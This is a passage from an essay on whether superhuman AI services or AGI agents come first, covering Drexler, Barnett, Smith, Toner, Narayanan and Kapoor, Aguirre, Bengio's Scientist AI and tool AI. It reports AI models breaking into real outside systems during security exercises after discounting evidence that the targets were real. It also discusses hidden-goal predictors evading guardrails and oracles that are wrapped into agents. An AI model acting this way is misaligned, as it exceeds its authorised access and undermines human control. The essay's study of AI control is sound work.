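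This reply defends the model but undermines the idea that narrow systems can supply everything people want. If a service can have a complete model of the world, reason about any subject and learn as it works, then it is general by almost any test of ability. It differs from an AGI agent only in that its tasks end, which is important for safety but doesn't make the service narrow.

Alexander also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services. If developers teach AI to reason well by letting it practice in simulated worlds, as evolution did with animals in the real one, the AI might acquire drives along with the skills. Drexler answers that human-like training can produce human-like skills without human-like goals, and that developers can then apply the skills to bounded jobs. Alexander asks whether thinking well requires some agency, since people constantly decide what to look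 at, which book to read and whom to ask for advice. He also expects eventual economic pressure to build agents, and says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

### Barnett's argument from cost

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model in the line that led to ChatGPT. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The report had given Barnett the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, beginning with the cheapest. That might be reasonable when training is cheap, but repeating very expensive training for every task would waste a lot of money.

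In his hypothetical example, it costs $1 trillion to train a model for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Developers can instead build one general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion. The total for *n* tasks is *n* trillion dollars with separate models and $999 billion plus *n* billion dollars with the general model.

| Tasks automated | A separate model for each task | One general model, adapted to each task | How many times more the separate models cost |
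|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | about 10 |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | about 91 |

Automating the first task costs the same with either method, but each task after that costs a thousandth as much with the general model. Separate models automate one more task for every trillion dollars spent, so automation spreads slowly through the economy. The general model automates nothing until almost a trillion dollars has been spent on training it, and then one task after another becomes cheap to automate.

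With these numbers, the general model is much cheaper because Barnett assumes that 99.9% of the cost of the first task is shared. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, about half the price of separate models, and automation would again be gradual. The real share probably varies by task, since adapting a language model to summarize contracts takes much less work than adapting one to stack boxes. Barnett himself says the suddenness is debatable, because each GPT model was somewhat more general than the one before. He guessed that getting from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take five to ten tenfold increases in training compute.

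He draws other conclusions that don't depend on the exact figures. Only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, so AI development will be concentrated among them. Most AI systems will also descend from a handful of models and may inherit the same faults. Specialized systems will survive, but for a different reason than Drexler gave. A company that only needs translation will want a small, cheap model that does nothing else, while one that wants an AI chief executive may pay for a very general one.

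Drexler could have seen some of this in his own main example. Google's translator already handled twelve language pairs with one network, with no increase in size and little loss in quality. Training one network to use what the languages had in common was more efficient than training twelve specialized ones.

Barnett's argument is weaker against the claim that superhuman services will come before AGI agents. A foundation model that only answers requests is not an AGI agent, however many tasks it can do, and companies can sell it as many different services. But the argument does undermine the expectation that generality would come last, as the sum of many narrow systems, because on Barnett's account developers build a general model first and then use it to make the services.

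### Drexler's later versions

Looking back at his report in 2023, Drexler acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single technology could now translate, summarize, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought the report's abstract model still fit, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through extra training and instructions. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier.

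He made two larger concessions. In 2019 he had argued that an AGI agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because it would have to contain all their functions. Language models showed how one system could contain a great many functions, and he admitted that this weakened the argument significantly, though not decisively. He also wrote that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. But language models strengthened his distinction between learning and acting. They had learned a great deal about the world from text alone, without acting in it, so the two were even more separate than he had claimed.

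Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, restates the view as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He describes large projects that use AI in many roles, organized like the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, and now says little about separate narrow systems. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticize each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialized systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan with fixed budgets and limited authority, and others check the results so that people can revise the plan. Superhuman systems could fill all of the AI roles without needing open-ended goals.

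Drexler believes that AI has been developing in this direction. He points to the growing use of systems with several components, and says that so-called agentic workflows organize work around particular tasks rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. This depends partly on how the systems are described. Drexler would call a coding agent a task-focused component, but someone else might call it an early general agent because it can take on almost any programming job and plan its own steps.

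The later version is also harder to test. Drexler now says he is analyzing what people could do, not predicting what they will do, and he allows that someone may build unified agents. Nothing that happens in the next few years would clearly refute a claim about what people could do, so his 2019 forecasts are more useful for judging whether he was right.

### How the predictions had fared by late 2026

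The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Drexler's forecast that AI would take over research piece by piece while people went on framing the problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that AI agents at Anthropic could reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI did worse on less well-defined work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

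But he was wrong about what kind of system would do the research. He wrote in 2019 that AI research would not need agents as components. That may still be true in principle, but the automated researchers at Anthropic were agents.

His view of generality has more clearly proved wrong. In 2019 he called generality "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across the whole range of human knowledge. The leading models of 2026 write programs, prove theorems and translate, and developers build these general models first and then specialize them. This doesn't settle whether specialist systems, which are still useful, beat general ones at particular tasks.

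The prediction that there would be little incentive to build AGI agents is harder to judge. Companies still don't sell any if an AGI agent must rewrite itself and pursue open-ended goals, as Drexler's usually do, but they are competing hard to sell agents that do many kinds of things. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI had opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request each time. Drexler was probably right that customers want services, but he underestimated how many would want one agent to provide them all.

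He also seems to have relied too much on bounded tasks to keep AI under control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted the evidence that the targets were real and carried on. They didn't need ambitions of their own to do this, because people had set up the limits of the task badly.

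Drexler predicted that people would keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less there and leaders like to keep their authority. So far they have, but they have not yet had much reason to hand these decisions to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such decisions, and in many cases should. The heads of AI at rival companies publicly defended keeping people in charge.

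Superhuman services, such as those behind recent results in mathematics and software security, arrived before any system that most researchers would call an AGI agent. Drexler's stronger forecast was that services would become superhuman at nearly all tasks before agents did. That has not happened yet, and the forecast may never be clearly tested, because he assumed that developers would have to do a lot of extra work to turn services into an agent. With a foundation model, they can give the same system either a bounded job or a long, open-ended one, so any advance in the services is quickly available to agents as well.

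## The view that today's uneven systems no longer fit the sequence

Drexler and his critics disagree about which kind of system will come first, but they all assume that neither has arrived. Some other writers argue that superintelligence is already here and others that AGI is, while a third group thinks the terms no longer help anyone sort AI systems. All of them start from the fact that the leading models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so their claims are easy to confuse. But the usual view that AGI comes first was wrong if only superintelligence has arrived, and right if only AGI has.

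### Smith's claim that superintelligence is here

The economics writer Noah Smith made the boldest claim, that language models are already superintelligent, in a March 2026 essay that Asia Times republished. He suggests that people a hundred years ago would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers did both better than anyone, people kept the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as recognizing patterns, reasoning and holding a conversation. Language models then learned to do those things roughly as well as people, and kept the old advantages because they run on computers. A model can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, work in every subject at once and keep going all night. For Smith, this combination is enough for superintelligence, even if the reasoning by itself is only as good as a fairly smart person's.

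Smith's best examples come from mathematics. Over a few months, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős as solved. The tools mostly searched the literature, but in at least two cases a model wrote an original proof with little human help. Smith quotes Terence Tao as saying that AI can try 20 techniques on each of a thousand problems, which no mathematician would do. In biology, GPT-5 planned experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might manage 20 to 30 in a good month. Some of that speed presumably came from the laboratory's robots.

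The argument depends on letting a system's strengths outweigh its weaknesses. Smith defends this by comparing people with animals. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit has sharper hearing, but people still took over the planet, and nobody concludes from these weaknesses that people aren't truly intelligent.

This shows that a species can dominate others without being best at everything, but not that AI is in the same position, because people never needed chimpanzees to give them goals or correct their work. Smith nearly concedes this when he says he would bet that AI could take control of the Earth today if it also had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, very capable robots, and full automation of everything that goes into producing AI. These are large additions, and long-term memory is one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI.

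Smith can place superintelligence before AGI partly because he holds them to different standards. He takes most discussion of AGI to be about when AI will surpass people at everything, which is a very high bar. For superintelligence, he asks only for abilities far beyond any person's, combined with roughly human reasoning. Bostrom did count a mind that is merely fast as one form of superintelligence, but he required it to be able to do everything a human mind can do, and Smith does not. Smith describes an uneven general system that is superintelligent in the single-field sense in several fields at once.

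### Who sets the task and checks the result

The best objection to Smith came from readers of his blog, Noahpinion. A physicist praised the essay and described a project he had been working on with GPT-5.2 for months. Another reader asked why, if the AI was superintelligent, the physicist didn't just tell it to do his job. Another commenter, a scientist, said that the model did in minutes what would take a PhD student days, but needed close supervision because it made foolish assumptions that no person would make. Smith himself quotes a summary of Google's research in which people still choose the problems, check every proof and decide what is new.

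People may need to choose an AI's problems because the results are for them, or because the AI can't tell an important problem from a trivial one. Only the second reason counts against the AI's ability. A hospital's board decides which operations its surgeons will offer, even though the surgeons are better at surgery. In a footnote to a later essay on Noahpinion, Smith says that mathematicians will still need to tell AI what kind of mathematics they want it to solve, and why, but he doesn't say which of these reasons he has in mind.

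The objection about checking has become weaker, at least in mathematics. Smith reports in the same essay that after an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Proof-checking software can also confirm a formal proof that no mathematician has read.

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI is probably superintelligent at proving theorems that someone has already stated, but it is not superintelligent at research as a whole, where somebody has to notice that a project is going wrong.

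Smith also suggests that AI may never become much better than people at judgment or conversation, because people may already be close to the best possible. He says Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when choosing where to have lunch. Nobody has measured such a limit, and Smith offers it only as a guess. If he is right, AI could never far exceed people in "virtually all domains", so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would never arrive, before or after AGI.

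### The *Nature* comment and "Jagged AGI"

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence, which they distinguish from superintelligence. According to Erika Johnson's article for their university, UC San Diego, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They also see no reason why an intelligent system must work like a human brain.

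Chen and his coauthors arrange the evidence in three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation. Another group at their university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, since hardly any people reach it.

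Their main premise is that the same evidence should count for machines as for people. People accept what others say and do as enough evidence of understanding, without looking inside their heads. Several philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin imagined a gigantic table that stored a suitable answer to every possible question. The table could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent, so he concluded that how a system produces its answers must also matter. He compared this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knows that someone has been making convincing fakes should look more closely.

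Maudlin may be right about intelligence, but his objection has little to do with when AI will become powerful. If the table's answers included a working design for a new drug, the drug would still cure people.

The more important problem is that a test result is weaker evidence of untested abilities in an AI model than in a person, so treating the two alike is less fair than it sounds. If a doctor passes her exams, it is safe to assume that she will also remember a patient she met yesterday, because in people these abilities nearly always go together. In AI they often don't. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher scores don't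 show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests cover only some of them.

In response to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do, Chen and his coauthors point out that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took one. This argument holds for skills a system already has, but it doesn't address a system that needs a lot of guidance to complete an unfamiliar task at work and needs the same guidance again the next day.

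The comment also seems to change its definition partway through. It starts from the common idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In reply to critics who mention tasks that involve a body, it says that judging machines by human abilities is biased. But Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that the comment's own definition judges them that way. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, criticizes it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A flexible system could have general intelligence and still fall short of people at many of the tasks that definitions of AGI include.

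The *Nature* comment handles autonomy in a similar way. It accepts that models don't set their own goals, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, found this much too quick, because general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations. Morris and colleagues also leave autonomy out of AGI, but OpenAI's definition requires it, so an oracle would not qualify however good its answers were.

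If Chen and his coauthors are right, AGI had arrived by early 2026 and general superintelligence had not, so the traditional order holds. In their view, AGI came without the sudden break that many people had expected.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, had suggested a more cautious label in April 2025. In his post *On Jagged AGI*, quoted in Willison (2025), he said he didn't know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, because the definitions were so unclear. But he thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI", since they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet so unreliable elsewhere that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked.

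Mollick assumes that a system can count as AGI because of what its strengths do to the world, despite its weaknesses. This is close to Karnofsky's way of defining AI by its effects. Mollick's own description creates a difficulty, because if a system needs an expert to tell where it can be trusted, the expert is supplying some of the generality. By December 2025, in *The Shape of AI* on One Useful Thing, he was considering whether AI could become extremely smart without ever quite covering everything people do. His example was memory. Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. In that case, superhuman abilities could keep accumulating for years without AGI, in any strict sense, ever arriving.

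### Toner's argument that the definitions have come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks arguing over whether AGI has arrived is a waste of effort. In her 2026 essay, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a group of related ideas rather than a single point. Most definitions differ over how well a system must perform and at which tasks, while Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system learns skills that weren't in its training data.

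These differences matter more than they once seemed to, because AI has progressed very unevenly and may meet one definition years before another. If it had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. For example, it would have learned to do most jobs at around the time it learned to pick up a new skill from a few examples. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

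One of Smith's readers suggested why so many people expected the definitions to converge. In computer science, there are large families of problems where an efficient method for any one would solve all the rest. People may have assumed that intelligence works the same way, so that a machine able to do one very demanding task could soon do all of them. The uneven abilities of 2026 systems are good evidence against that assumption.

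Toner argues that a vague term like "AGI" is useful only while the technology it describes is far off. When AI could do little more than read zip codes or filter spam, people used "AGI" in roughly the same way, for something much more capable and flexible. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so people now use the term for very different things. One person may mean o3 with a web browser, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She would rather have people name the particular change they expect, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or use vivid milestones like those Ajeya Cotra has proposed.

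But Toner keeps the word "superintelligence". Although she admits it is fuzzy too, she thinks it is still far enough from current AI to indicate a direction, as "AGI" was twenty years ago.

"Superintelligence" is probably no better defined than "AGI". Smith already uses the word for current systems. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) uses a version of it for people and AI who become more capable by doing research together. A reader of Toner's essay complained that "weird, bad and misleading definitions" of superintelligence were starting to appear as well. Toner's own definition, AI that is far smarter than people in "most or all ways", has the same ambiguity that she finds in AGI. If progress stays uneven, AI could be far ahead in most ways long before it is ahead in all of them, and people would again disagree about whether superintelligence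 had arrived.

Toner could reply that she only needs the word to mean "much further than this", and it probably still does for most readers. But that meaning is too loose to determine which comes first. Genewein and colleagues set a standard for ASI that is clear enough to show that no current system meets it, but "AGI" becomes just as clear once a writer defines it, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with ten abilities. A writer can settle the order only after defining both terms.

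### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think a better definition of AGI would help. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that nothing in particular would happen on the day a system met one. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI's arrival to be that clear or its effects to be that immediate.

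Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in every type of AGI definition. OpenAI's, which refers to economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than the system itself, so no laboratory could test for it. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is very hard to observe, and they expect AI to transform society long before it resembles people in every way. Most definitions rely on benchmarks, which developers can learn to beat without building anything useful.

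To show how little the AGI label would reveal, they imagine a much improved o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it would arguably satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it would still fail at many real jobs, and it couldn't learn from experience unless its developers retrained it.

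Narayanan and Kapoor also accuse people who worry about AGI of confusing capability with power. Capability is the ability to solve a given task correctly, and power is the ability to change the environment. For example, being able to write banking software is a capability, while having the password to a bank's servers is power. Developers build capability into a system, but people decide how much power to give it. They conclude that people can keep even a very capable AI as a tool, and they expect businesses to have good reasons to do so.

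The distinction is useful because much of the debate about order assumes that whatever is most intelligent will be in charge. It works less well for skills that are ways of gaining power. A system that is superhuman at chemistry can't do much in a laboratory until someone gives it access, but one that is superhuman at hacking may be able to get access without permission. During security exercises, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems that nobody had decided to give them power over.

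### Slow diffusion and uses that need few adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AGI would bring no sudden change, mainly because a technology takes time to spread through an economy, a process called diffusion. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganize their work, and governments had to write new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well. Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

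For ordinary jobs, this has held up fairly well. Even Smith, who is sure superintelligence is here, finds that daily life has changed little. But products have come faster than the 2025 essay might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor noted then that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, and by December 2026 OpenAI was selling agents that browse the web and buy things. Still, selling a product is only the beginning of diffusion, and a hospital or law firm may need years to change how it works.

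A cyberattack needs no such changes, because a single group can use a new tool against millions of people who have never adopted it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, without human direction. Until other companies caught up, Anthropic's decisions about who could use the model mattered more than how quickly the economy could adapt.

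Tools can also spread among attackers without help from institutions. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that an AI hacking framework called ARTEX kept spreading after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and about 90% of them first appeared after the removal. These counts don't measure how much damage the tool did, because an exposed panel is not an attack.

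Saxe gives the best defense of Narayanan and Kapoor on this point in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. He argues that attackers use the easiest method that gets them what they want, which for most is still a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw that is already public. Because these methods don't require newly discovered flaws, most attackers have little reason to rush to adopt AI that finds more. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly multiply ordinary attacks. It is less reassuring about the few attackers, such as governments, who want to get into well-defended systems and do need new flaws.

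A few adopters can help defenders too. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, mentions that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them, permanently closing them to attackers. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, warn that old banking and airline systems won't all be repaired in time, and that a few years of constant hacks may follow. Slow diffusion makes this worse because defenses have to reach almost everyone, while a single adopter can begin an attack.

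Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions. They leave military AI for later essays, although a single army can put a new weapon to use. They also concede that if AI could keep improving itself, the effects might include sudden jumps, and this too would need only a few adopters, the AI companies. AI could reach AGI while still far from such self-improvement, they add, "or vice versa". In their subtitle, they claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, but their argument supports only the narrower claim that AGI is not such a threshold. A skill that a few people could use against millions might still be such a threshold, and AI could reach it before or after AGI.

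## Superhuman tools without autonomy, and whether they would stay that way

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep capable AI as a tool because doing so will suit them. Other researchers would rather not rely on that. They propose building AI that far exceeds people at science or medicine but doesn't act on its own, and holding back autonomous systems until someone can make them safe. They are recommending superhuman ability before AGI more than predicting it. Whether people could stick to this plan depends largely on how easily someone can turn a superhuman tool into an agent.

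### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has the most sweeping plan. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to the essay's executive summary, existing systems tend to lack at least one of these. Some are very capable but narrow, some are general but need constant supervision, and some act alone but only within a small area. Full AGI, in his sense, would combine all three. Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them entirely.

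Aguirre worries much less about systems that have only one of the three properties. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives the examples of a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take a lot of managing. He would prohibit only the combination of all three, at least until developers can guarantee that it is safe. He would back this up with hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, which makes them pay for harm even if they weren't careless.

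Aguirre's plan leaves room for what he calls Tool AI. This includes general oracles that only answer questions, superhuman systems for single fields, and collections of components that people can monitor, much like Drexler's services. People would have to make the important decisions. The developer of any system with some autonomy would have to estimate how likely it was to go wrong and justify the estimate. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they publish the average time between failures. Aguirre thinks people would give up "surprisingly little", because the world already has physicists and biologists who could use such tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer.

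If the plan worked, AI could be superhuman in many fields for decades without any system reaching AGI as Aguirre or OpenAI defines it. But Aguirre concedes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily get it to carry out tasks with many steps. A leading language model would probably count as strongly autonomous by that standard even if its developer sold it only for answering questions, because a short program can carry out the commands the model writes and feed the results back to it. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre described current systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something", but that describes how people were using them, which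 can change within hours.

### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove AI's goals as well as limit what it can do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three before people could lose control of it, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only estimate probabilities.

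Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine computes what those theories imply about a particular question. Bengio and his coauthors use Go to explain the division. The rules fit on about a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. They expect the same to hold for the real world, where the laws of physics are short but predicting how molecules behave takes enormous computation. If so, the world model could find good theories from relatively little data, then generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needs.

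The paper describes the method without equations, but the basic calculation is short:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and L(T) is the length of the theory in bits. The first line gives each theory a weight, which is higher if the theory is short and makes the data likely. Legg and Hutter used the same preference for simplicity to weight their environments. In the second line, X is a question and Y is a possible answer. Each theory gives a probability for the answer, and the machine averages these probabilities using the weights.

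Suppose two theories about a drug are equally simple and fit the data equally well. One implies a 60% chance of liver damage at a high dose, and the other implies no chance. The inference machine should output 30%. An ordinary neural network can fit the same data by settling on either theory, so it might predict with high confidence that the drug is safe.

Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would take a sentence on a website as evidence only that somebody wrote it, and would assess separately whether it is true and why the person wrote it. It could therefore predict what a liar would say without learning to lie.

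The system might still develop goals. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answers affect the world. If training rewarded accuracy over many years, for example, the system could do better by making the world more predictable. A forecast can also make itself come true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail causes its customers to withdraw their money. Either of two forecasts might then prove correct if the system gave it, and the system could choose between them. To prevent this, Bengio and his coauthors propose training the system on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from later events, and giving it no memory between questions. They would also ask it about an imaginary world in which its prediction has no effect.

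They acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models. They also explain how a user could defeat the purpose of the design by building an agent out of Scientist AI, which would itself still have no goals. The user writes a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. To guard against this, they propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and block any that seem too dangerous.

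### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that training an honest AI requires changing only the training objective and how the developer presents the data.

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument for the approach, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). The paper requires a training process that never adjusts the predictor in response to what happened after someone used its answers. It also adds a guardrail, an ordinary program that checks each answer before releasing it. The program uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer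 if the increase is above a set limit.

A predictor with a hidden plan would have to get past this guardrail repeatedly, by understating the danger in many related answers. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor understates the danger in 20 answers, and each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong in that way. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of all 20 occurring together is about one in a hundred billion billion. The errors would be much more likely to line up if training had rewarded the predictor for bringing about some outcome. The paper's training process gives no such reward, so it could favor a dangerous combination of errors only by accident. The paper's main theorem uses this reasoning to set an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are very rare among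 all those training could produce.

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that contain the predictor. The paper also gives no algorithm for an important practical step, sorting an enormous amount of text into facts and mere claims, though it lists what the sorting must achieve. Whether the predictor could compete with the leading models depends on other assumptions. The safety case is therefore a good reason to try building such a system, but it is little evidence yet that a superhuman one is possible.

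LawZero is the group most committed to AI without goals, but it expects people to want AI that acts, and it does not intend to do without agents altogether. In its 2026 design, separate code that people can inspect would handle any actions, such as searching the web, and the predictor would check those actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the system to agents as part of the group's current research.

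### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has a commercial version of the same hope. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. Once those restrictions ended, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to work on what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. Suleyman expects a series of superintelligences for particular fields to be easier to control than one that can do anything.

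His main example is medicine. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a later study in which the system solved 83% of such cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. It also outperformed physicians on more ordinary emergency cases, by 80% to 47%. The patients were simulated, and much of a doctor's job is not diagnosis, but this is still a good example of superhuman skill in a bounded field without anything like AGI.

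But MAI-DxO has some agency within each case, because it asks questions, orders tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. The case ends when it reaches a diagnosis. Suleyman's limits apply mostly to the task and leave the system a fair amount of choice within it.

Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and cope with the stresses of life. This part of his plan is less bounded because it isn't limited to a specific field. He admits that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster, and that companies and governments would have to cooperate to prevent this.

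### Karnofsky's tools and Bostrom's oracles

The debate over whether such limits would last predates these proposals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, for neglecting the possibility that AGI would be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. The software has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into choosing a particular route.

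In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes Karnofsky's more exact version of the distinction between tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to the user with an explanation. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software. He thought an AGI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and far safer, and that people should expect AGI to work this way by default.

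Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year that a driver can judge a route because everyone knows what driving involves, but a plan to cure cancer might have thousands of consequences that nobody would think to ask about. To display the plan usefully, the AI would have to know which consequences people care about, which was much of the problem Karnofsky hoped tools would avoid. Gwern mentions a related point by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a summary might leave out an important drawback or make the plan sound as attractive as possible.

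Someone could reply that a well-designed tool would choose its answer without considering how the reader will react, as a commenter suggests in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion of Karnofsky's post. But the commenter admits that the more exactly he defines the difference between a tool and an agent, the less sure he is that nearly all powerful AI will be tools.

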